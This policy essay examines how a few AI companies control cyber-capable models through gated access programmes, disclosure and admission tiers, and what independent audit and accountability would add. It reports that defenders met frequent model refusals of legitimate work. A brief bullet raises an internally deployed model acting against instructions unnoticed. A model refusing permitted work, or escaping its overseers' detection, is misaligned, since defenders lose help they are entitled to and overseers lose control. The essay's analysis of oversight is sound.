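# Independent audit and accountability for private control of security-relevant AI capabilities

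## What security-relevant AI capabilities do private companies control?

Some AI models can now find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks at least as well as skilled human specialists. A handful of American companies own the strongest of these models. The companies decide who may use the models, for what, and how much outsiders learn about them. Power grids, banks and government offices run on software that could be attacked this way, so a few managers' decisions about access or secrecy can affect people who have never dealt with the company.

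An audit is an outside check of an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence that is not public. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Neither implies that a company has done anything wrong.

### Flaws, attacks and repairs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an intruder do something the owner never intended, such as read private files or take over a machine. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses a vulnerability. A patch is the software maker's fix, and it protects a machine only once someone installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. Zero-days are especially valuable to intruders because even an owner who installs every patch immediately is exposed to them.

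Defenders and attackers need the same skill from a model to find vulnerabilities in code, and differ only in what they do with the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry body, therefore treats cyber capability as inherently dual-use. In a two-week defensive exercise, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute used a range of models to search a staging copy of the Institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

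After a vulnerability is discovered, the defender has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, while the attacker needs only one machine that somebody missed. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By then, software makers were already issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. The number of fixes kept growing. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) cites the NCSC's head as saying that vendors had fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

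By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and it attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. This suggests that criminals did not yet have unrestricted use of models that find zero-days in bulk.

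### What the strongest models can do

The most demanding public test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no intentionally planted route to compromise, which models had to break into on their own (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but needed a median of 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve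 Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, which limits what can be concluded from the results. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public can do. They are closer to describing the capabilities OpenAI holds, since a developer can run its own model without the safeguards it applies to customers.

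Results on real products are less lopsided. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular tested both models on challenges involving actual software and hardware, again with nothing planted. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite".

OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model meets the "Critical" threshold of the company's internal risk policy. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find zero-days in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them without human direction. The AI Security Institute said its own results support that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

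People disagree about how surprising any of this should be. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that the models were following a long trend. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) traces it from a single flaw that an AI system found and patched in the database SQLite in 2024, through 15 zero-days that Berkeley researchers found with commercial models in spring 2025, to roughly 20 from Google's Big Sleep agent that summer. AI companies fund the Forum, and he testified before the Astra models came out. In December the NCSC titled its own assessment *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Both views can be right, because a steady trend can still carry models past the point where existing defences fail. If Meserole is right, though, companies and governments cannot claim they had no warning.

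The companies that hold such models include OpenAI, which has the two Astra models, and Anthropic, which has Mythos 5 and sells a version with reduced cyber abilities as Fable 5. Google has Big Sleep and its own frontier models. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, have each published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but this is weaker evidence that they own a model at this level. Nobody can yet rank the companies on Zero Energy, because the institute has published results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other developers' models later.

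Their lead is also fairly short. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten. The leading companies therefore mostly control a period of months in which only they, and those they give access to, have the newest capabilities. Much can be done in that time, such as fixing flaws that the next open model would otherwise find.

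### The powers that make up control

Control, in this context, means the power to decide who uses a capability, for what, on what terms, and what others learn about it. It breaks down into six powers:

- training the model
- holding its weights
- admitting and removing users
- seeing what users do
- using unreleased models internally
- deciding what to disclose

A single company usually holds all six for its own closed models, but the technology doesn't require that. For instance, a government could hold a copy of the weights, or an outside panel could decide on admissions.

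The company that trains a model chooses which abilities to strengthen or weaken before release, and decides at what point an ability counts as dangerous. In February, the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' thresholds, which differ considerably. Amazon's refers to helping a moderately skilled person discover and exploit new, high-value vulnerabilities, while one of Meta's refers to the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. The same model could therefore exceed one firm's threshold but not another's. The forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant".

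Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards, which is why publishing the weights cannot be undone and why theft is so serious. OpenAI says it has introduced stricter isolation for Astra inside the company and encrypts its checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Even if the weights are secure, others can copy some of the model's abilities. Meserole describes rivals training their own models on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which passes on much of the skill but none of the safeguards.

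Companies decide whom to admit mainly through gated access, in which a developer lets only organisations it has vetted use a model or some of its abilities. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities first, with wider defensive use to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a similar arrangement. Companies can also remove users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, including trusted partners. Although a government order prompted the cutoff, defenders who had come to rely on the models lost access overnight and had no say in the decision.

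More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since said in an open letter that AI developers should give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents. The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. Developers therefore still decide whether a hospital under attack gets such help.

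How much a developer can see of what users do depends on where the model runs. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can record requests and answers, refuse some of them and look for patterns of misuse, which is how companies catch attackers. This access can also give companies an unusual view of their customers. For example, a water utility that asks a hosted model to search its systems may be giving the supplier a list of its weak points, unless the contract prevents it. Governments see this information largely when companies pass it on, and the channels Meserole describes for doing so are voluntary.

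Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, including one it has not released. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for more government access, estimates that in early 2026 the models available only to company staff were about two months ahead of the public ones. Some release dates make that plausible. OpenAI announced its o3 model four months before releasing it, and was testing Astra's cyber abilities by early August, ahead of a September launch. The institute mainly criticizes a presidential order of June 2, which invites developers to let the US government test new models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and because the testing is tied to a planned release, officials may never test a model that a company keeps for itself. The order mentions working out with developers whether models "under development"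 qualify, but the institute finds it unclear whether officials could test them.

The last power, over disclosure, determines how much anyone else knows about the other five. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. The disclosure was prompt and valuable to outsiders, but OpenAI decided what to test, when to speak and how much detail to give. It had the same control over its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the newer model, including the section on internal deployment. Developers can withhold findings as well as models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with weaknesses that their models found in cryptography.

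### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body the actor answers to. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body, and the consequences can range from a fine to the loss of a post or a reputation. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" is often loose praise for openness or good behaviour.

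Bovens said explicitly that transparency alone does not meet this definition, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. OpenAI's August announcement, for example, informed everyone but did not put the company before a body with the job of questioning its account and the power to act on the answer.

The June export controls came closer to accountability as Bovens defines it. The Commerce Department was the forum, and Anthropic lost the right to serve many of its users. The department eased the restrictions in two steps at the end of the month, after what it called "progress" on safeguards. But it had stepped in because it learned that users could get around the models' safeguards, not because Anthropic had a standing duty to explain how it protects the models. Bovens's definition also covers government officials who cut off a company's customers,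 so one can ask which court or committee will hear their reasons.

### Evaluation, audit, regulation and supervision

People often use these four words interchangeably, so a company that has allowed one of them may appear to have accepted all four.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation, Zero Energy, showed that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network. It was not designed to assess whether OpenAI guards the model's weights well or picks its testers fairly.

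An audit examines the organisation. An auditor could check OpenAI's statement that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints against a written security standard by inspecting the storage systems, the list of key holders and the records of who used the keys. Good evaluation results cannot replace an audit, because a company might measure its model's abilities carefully and still leave the weights where too many employees can copy them.

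Regulation means binding rules with penalties for breaking them. US export-control law is an example, and it allowed the Commerce Department to issue an order to Anthropic. The June 2 testing scheme is not regulation in this sense, because developers may decline to take part.

A supervisor monitors particular firms continuously, can demand information from them, and can require changes before any harm occurs. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal figures throughout the year, question managers about them, and can order a bank to hold more capital while it is still solvent.

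## Who decides which organisations may use the most capable cyber models?

For most of 2026, staff at the company that trained a cyber-capable model decided which outsiders could use it. They often consulted the US government, which by the autumn had a formal role in Anthropic's most sensitive admissions. Anthropic and OpenAI started the year with different ideas about how selective to be, but by November both were sorting applicants into tiers and reserving the strongest capabilities for a small top tier.

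### How Anthropic chose its partners

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners could do a lot of scanning before paying.

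The list is sensible. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update gets the fix, so a few large software makers can protect many people. But Anthropic gave no criteria beyond the importance of the software, and open-source maintainers were the only group it invited to apply for Mythos. Some partners also had business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models through their cloud services, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were not on the list. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have picked the same partners without those ties, though their inclusion is not evidence of favouritism, since almost any list would include the big cloud and operating-system companies.

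Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On June 2 the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closer to giving a criterion, saying that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

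Counting the people at risk makes sense if the aim is to protect as many as possible with each admission, but it predictably favours organisations with the widest reach. A company whose software runs in half the world's hospitals scores far higher than a water authority that serves five million people with its own control system, even though an attack could be just as harmful to each of the authority's customers. Anthropic said "most" partners, so it presumably made exceptions, but it gave no estimates for individual organisations that anyone could check.

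Outsiders do not know who all the partners are. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reports that BT was the first British firm to join publicly. A small group of Indian organisations joined in June, but their names are undisclosed, according to *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Free Press Journal). There may be a good security reason for this, since intruders could use a full list to choose whose accounts to steal. But it also means that a bank's customers cannot find out whether their bank asked for access and failed to get it.

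### Who learns of a flaw first

When a partner uses the model to scan its own software, its engineers see the results and decide when to fix the problem and what to tell customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated May 22, reports a total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity after the first weeks. Most of that count came from partners' reports to Anthropic, and outsiders could not verify it at the time because the details of unfixed flaws have to stay secret. Some of the component figures are more concrete. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

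Anthropic itself searched open-source software for flaws, and so learned of them first. It scanned more than 1,000 projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 deserved the severity rating. The findings that the model rated high or critical were therefore usually real flaws, but it quite often overstated their severity.

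The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, find out next. By late May Anthropic had told them about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. So for some time Anthropic and its contractors knew of hundreds of dangerous weaknesses in widely used software that its maintainers did not know about. The delay was probably less serious than it sounds, since fixing a serious bug took two weeks on average and several maintainers who could not keep up had asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for unvetted findings, and Anthropic sent them 1,129.

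The public is the last to learn of a vulnerability. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of publishing a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Within that limit, the company decides which findings to check first and how quickly to pass them on. At the launch, it published cryptographic hashes of many unfixed flaws. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that does not reveal the text, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it already had them in April. The hashes are a useful check on the company's honesty, but they do not speed up reports to maintainers, and they cover only the flaws that Anthropic chose to hash.

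### Europe's five-month wait

The first users of Anthropic's Mythos model were mainly American companies and government agencies, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, although Britain's AI Security Institute could test it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was not among the first users. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, asking for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model, IAPP reported, in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the company's side of the talks.

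Anthropic agreed in principle soon afterwards, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the offer followed a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on May 29 and would have made ENISA the first EU agency in Glasswing. A source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the European side needed to set up "secure access". Heise, citing the Financial Times, reports that they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, which is a reasonable worry for any public agency that runs a foreign company's model on sensitive code.

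The US export order of June then barred Anthropic from serving ENISA for more than two weeks, whatever the company wanted to do. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) notes that the order covered all foreign nationals, even those working for Anthropic in the United States.

On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the five months since Anthropic's announcement with the week or so that ENISA waited for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had just released Astra to the general public while Mythos 5 was still restricted. However, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber,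 so OpenAI seems to have been quicker with restricted models too.

It is unclear what ended the three-month delay in giving ENISA access to Mythos 5. EU rules on the riskiest AI models had become enforceable on August 2, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, but nobody has said whether this helped end the delay. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither side has disclosed which safeguards were switched on in the version ENISA is testing, and the agency would learn much less about the danger from a model that refuses most offensive requests.

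### Anthropic's rules since October

Anthropic began widening access in August by changing what users receive, which partly avoids the question of whom to trust. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The company therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns only a list of findings and suggested fixes, so a customer cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put the model inside their tools on the same principle.

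Direct access now goes through an application process. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms as they stood in early December:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
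| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

This is a clear improvement on April. A small testing firm can read what Red Team Access requires: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and proof of recent work. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply for Defense Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for the top tier, and Anthropic says the lowest tier suits most such operators.

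The company still has wide discretion. An October version of the same page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), listed factors that could lead Anthropic to reject an applicant: the legal environment in the applicant's country, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but they involve political judgements about governments. The December version omits the list, though Anthropic may still use it.

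For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation "in collaboration with the US government". A European firm that tests power grids may therefore depend on American officials as well as on an American company. Rejected applicants at any tier can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic may withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Applicants cannot tell whether it treats similar cases alike, but an outside audit of admission decisions could check this.

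### OpenAI's route to a similar system

OpenAI introduced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after the Glasswing launch, it criticised the idea of a small hand-picked group, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed using increasingly automated identity checks and other objective criteria, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was then admitting about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's position also suited it commercially, since it was competing with Anthropic for the same customers.

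Even then, OpenAI kept its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In August it renamed the tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the filters that screen ordinary users' cyber requests, while Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied 1.5% of the time for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, complied 95.0% of the time. OpenAI built the test around work that models tend to refuse, so Blue may still be useful for everyday defence, but a researcher who needs working exploits has to get into Red.

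OpenAI then became stricter with Astra. As with Mythos, the company first allowed only a small group it chose to use the model for the most advanced cyber work. But within days OpenAI put the general version on sale, trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that in its tests Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies a tighter limit to accounts it considers higher risk, so two customers who ask the same question may get different answers.

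These limits hinder defenders. In August many frequently met refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI warned before the Astra launch that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work. Users who have been admitted can also lose access. After an error of its own disrupted some users' access to Daybreak, OpenAI apologised and asked them to verify themselves again, but said that reapplying did not guarantee they would get back in.

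By November OpenAI required even organisations in Daybreak Red to get separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, its newest security model, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The company has done more than most to address cost, a barrier that vetting does not affect. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, though it still chooses who benefits.

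### Does a private company have the right to choose?

The main argument for restricting access to the most capable cyber models is that it gives defenders time to fix some flaws before attackers can find them. Defenders need that time because repairs take longer than attacks. The restriction works only if attackers lack an equally good model in the meantime and defenders use the time to make repairs.

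Attackers probably lacked a model as capable as Mythos for a while. Anthropic estimated in June that many other AI companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, which is roughly consistent with the UK institute's estimate that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months.

The evidence on repairs is more mixed. Mozilla clearly benefited a lot from early access. By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, although Anthropic points out that it was early in the 90-day period and that its count probably missed some fixes. Over three weeks that spring, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, and they managed this largely because they were repairing their own code. Many defenders seem to have lacked people to write and install patches, which a place in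 Glasswing would not have given them. The head start from early access helped most where the partner already had plenty of engineers.

The main objection to gating is that a private company decides who gets protection against serious harm without being accountable to the people affected. Anthropic makes such a decision when it gives one country's telephone network access to Mythos this month and makes another's wait. Governments also ration protection, such as vaccines, but voters can remove a government and courts can review its decisions. People served by the network that has to wait have no comparable power over Anthropic. They did not agree to its criteria, and they may never learn that it made a decision about them.

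Better technical judgement can't settle every case either. Suppose the agency that protects a country's power grid also breaks into the phones of opposition politicians. Giving it a powerful model might help prevent blackouts and also help it spy on its critics. Withholding the model to protect those critics leaves ordinary citizens exposed. Engineers in San Francisco have no special right to make that trade-off for another country. They also have a financial interest in the outcome. Axios notes that selective access lets the labs make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers.

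One reply is that somebody must choose. Releasing the model to everyone would also have been a choice, and a worse one for most of the people the objection is meant to protect. Keeping it entirely inside the company would have left thousands of flaws in place for the next capable model to find. This seems right, and it is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to gate Mythos in April, but it doesn't justify keeping the reasons private or leaving refused applicants with nobody else to turn to. Anthropic could have fixed both problems without giving anyone else access to the model.

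A second reply is that waiting for a legitimate body would have done too much harm. No such body was ready in April, and governments might have needed a year to create one. But company control can also cause delays. The agency that European taxpayers fund to warn them about this kind of threat waited five months for the model. US officials also resisted wider access to Mythos, so Anthropic was not responsible for all of the delay.

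A company that stays ahead of its rivals keeps its power over who gets access, because it chooses again with each new model. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, and then with 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI moved from GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber in under seven months. Defenders of gating also argue that this power is temporary because rivals soon catch up, which is probably true for any single model.

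The emergency argument looks strong for the first weeks of Glasswing and weaker with each month after that. Anthropic seems to have partly agreed, since it suggested in the launch announcement that in the medium term an independent third-party body "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Eight months later, Anthropic was still deciding which organisations to admit, with the US government's help in the top tier.

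### When SpaceX decided where Starlink worked

Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows how much can depend on a private company's decisions when it controls an essential service. Starlink, a satellite network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provides internet access through small portable dishes. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for the service, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukraine's troops, hospitals and businesses soon relied on the network, and no other company could have replaced it.

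That September, Ukrainian forces sent naval drones guided through Starlink towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The network did not cover the area, and Musk refused Ukrainian officials' request to extend it. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn coverage off, but Isaacson later corrected this to say that coverage there had never been on. Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", and he also cited US sanctions on Crimea. In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious episode from that same September, in which Musk ordered coverage shut down over parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

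Only Musk's refusal over Crimea is undisputed, and he had decent reasons for it. A private company should perhaps not help attack a nuclear power's fleet on its own initiative. But the objection about authority would also apply if he had agreed, because one businessman would still have decided a question of war. He could do so because he controlled the satellites and Ukraine could not turn to a competitor.

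The US government later bought part of that control. CNN reported that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon in September 2022 to pay for the service, which SpaceX said would cost nearly $400 million for the following year. Musk dropped the request in October after it became public. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine but kept most of the terms secret. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon, rather than the Ukrainian government, decide where in Ukraine they would work. Ukraine was using more than 42,000 terminals at the time, so the reported deal covered only about 1% of the total.

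## How can concentration of control be measured without assuming bad faith?

Musk was able to refuse on his own to extend Starlink to Crimea, and Ukraine had no other supplier to ask. Both facts are clear even though people still argue about his reasons. A structural assessment examines facts like these about what an actor can do alone, whatever it intends. For cyber-capable models, the assessment should cover concentration of control, the degree to which a few people or organisations can make the important decisions without anyone else's consent.

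Outsiders can't observe what an AI company's managers intend. Contracts, voting rights and lists of who holds which passwords are easier to check, and they often remain in place after the managers leave. Companies may also find an assessment based on these records easier to accept, since a bad result is not an accusation against anyone.

### Harm without malice

On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) traces the crash to a bug in the program that checks such files before release. Staff trusted that check, and similar files had worked since March. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than 8 million Windows systems had gone into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that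 led to mass IT outage*. Urgent Communications' *CrowdStrike blames crash on buggy security-content update* reports that travellers and hospital patients were among those affected. Ten days later, about 99% of the Falcon programs were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The cause was a mistake, but the scale of the damage came from how CrowdStrike distributed its updates. The company released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. They had no such choice over the configuration files, which CrowdStrike sent out quickly to keep up with new attacks. An assessor could have discovered this a month earlier, regardless of how careful the staff were, by asking whether CrowdStrike could change something on all its customers' machines at once without their agreement.

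CrowdStrike then promised to release these files gradually, let customers decide when and where to install them, and hire outsiders to review its code and quality checks. None of these measures required a finding of bad faith, and most of them limit how far one company's error can spread.

A company that controls a cyber-capable model could cause harm through a similar error, for instance by wrongly suspending every hospital's account. There are other routes that need no bad intentions at the top:

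- **Theft.** An intruder may copy the weights despite careful security.
- **Coercion.** A government or a criminal can put pressure on the few people who are able to cut off users or hand over findings. The US export order of June showed how quickly an official instruction to one company can reach customers everywhere.
- **A change of owner.** A buyer may drop voluntary promises that the previous managers kept faithfully.
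- **A misbehaving model.** If a model that a company uses internally starts acting against instructions, people outside may have no way to notice or stop it.

Spreading control more widely doesn't reduce all of these risks. If ten companies hold copies of the same weights, a thief has ten places to try. But a company can share decisions without sharing copies, for example by requiring an outside signature before a long cutoff.

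A high degree of concentration does not prove that harm will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI might lead to catastrophe, argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated power must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. A structural assessment can identify where correction would depend on the same people who made the mistake.

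### Precedents in auditing, national security and philosophy

Financial auditors have long checked the work of people who are mostly honest. The PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, requires them in *AS 1000* (2024) to exercise professional scepticism, which includes "Not assuming that management is honest or dishonest". They look for misstatements "whether due to error or fraud", may not settle for unpersuasive evidence, and must consider their own bias as well as management's. They therefore make the same request for bank statements whether or not a finance director is honest, so the request does not imply suspicion.

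Financial auditing offers a suitable attitude, but it mainly checks whether the accounts are right, and a company can have accurate accounts while one person controls everything. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security, considers control directly. Its definition, in *§ 800.208 Control* of the online federal code (eCFR), covers the power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised". Those matters include ending significant contracts, setting rules for secret technical information, and appointing or dismissing employees who have access to critical technology. An assessor of an AI company could use much of that list unchanged.

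The committee's examples also show that ownership percentages can be a misleading measure of control. A foreign fund with 7% of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. Another investor, with 20%, does not have control if it has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive and kept only a couple of narrow protections.

A separate rule applies to American firms that want to handle classified information. Under the eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a firm can count as foreign-influenced if a foreign party has power over it, even if that party isn't using the power, so officials don't have to prove that the party was planning to spy. Officials then negotiate a remedy that matches the degree of influence. For a small shareholder with no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. Where a foreign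 owner effectively controls the firm, approved US citizens may have to cast the owner's votes in its place, which lets the owner keep its investment but prevents it from interfering.

This is a good template, with two qualifications. Officials also weigh past conduct, specifically any record of espionage or of breaking US law. And only foreign power triggers the process, though an American owner with the same rights could do the same damage through error or under blackmail. An even-handed assessment of AI companies would apply the same questions to every owner and to any government that holds a model with security-relevant capabilities.

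Power can matter even when it is unused, according to the philosopher Philip Pettit in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003). Someone who can interfere in your life at will and with impunity dominates you, even if they are kind and leave you alone. You escape harm only by luck or by keeping them happy. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination and traces the idea back to Rome. American colonists used it against Britain in the eighteenth century, arguing that a parliament that could take one penny from them without their consent could also take their last. According to *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), he objects to arbitrary interference, not to interference as such.

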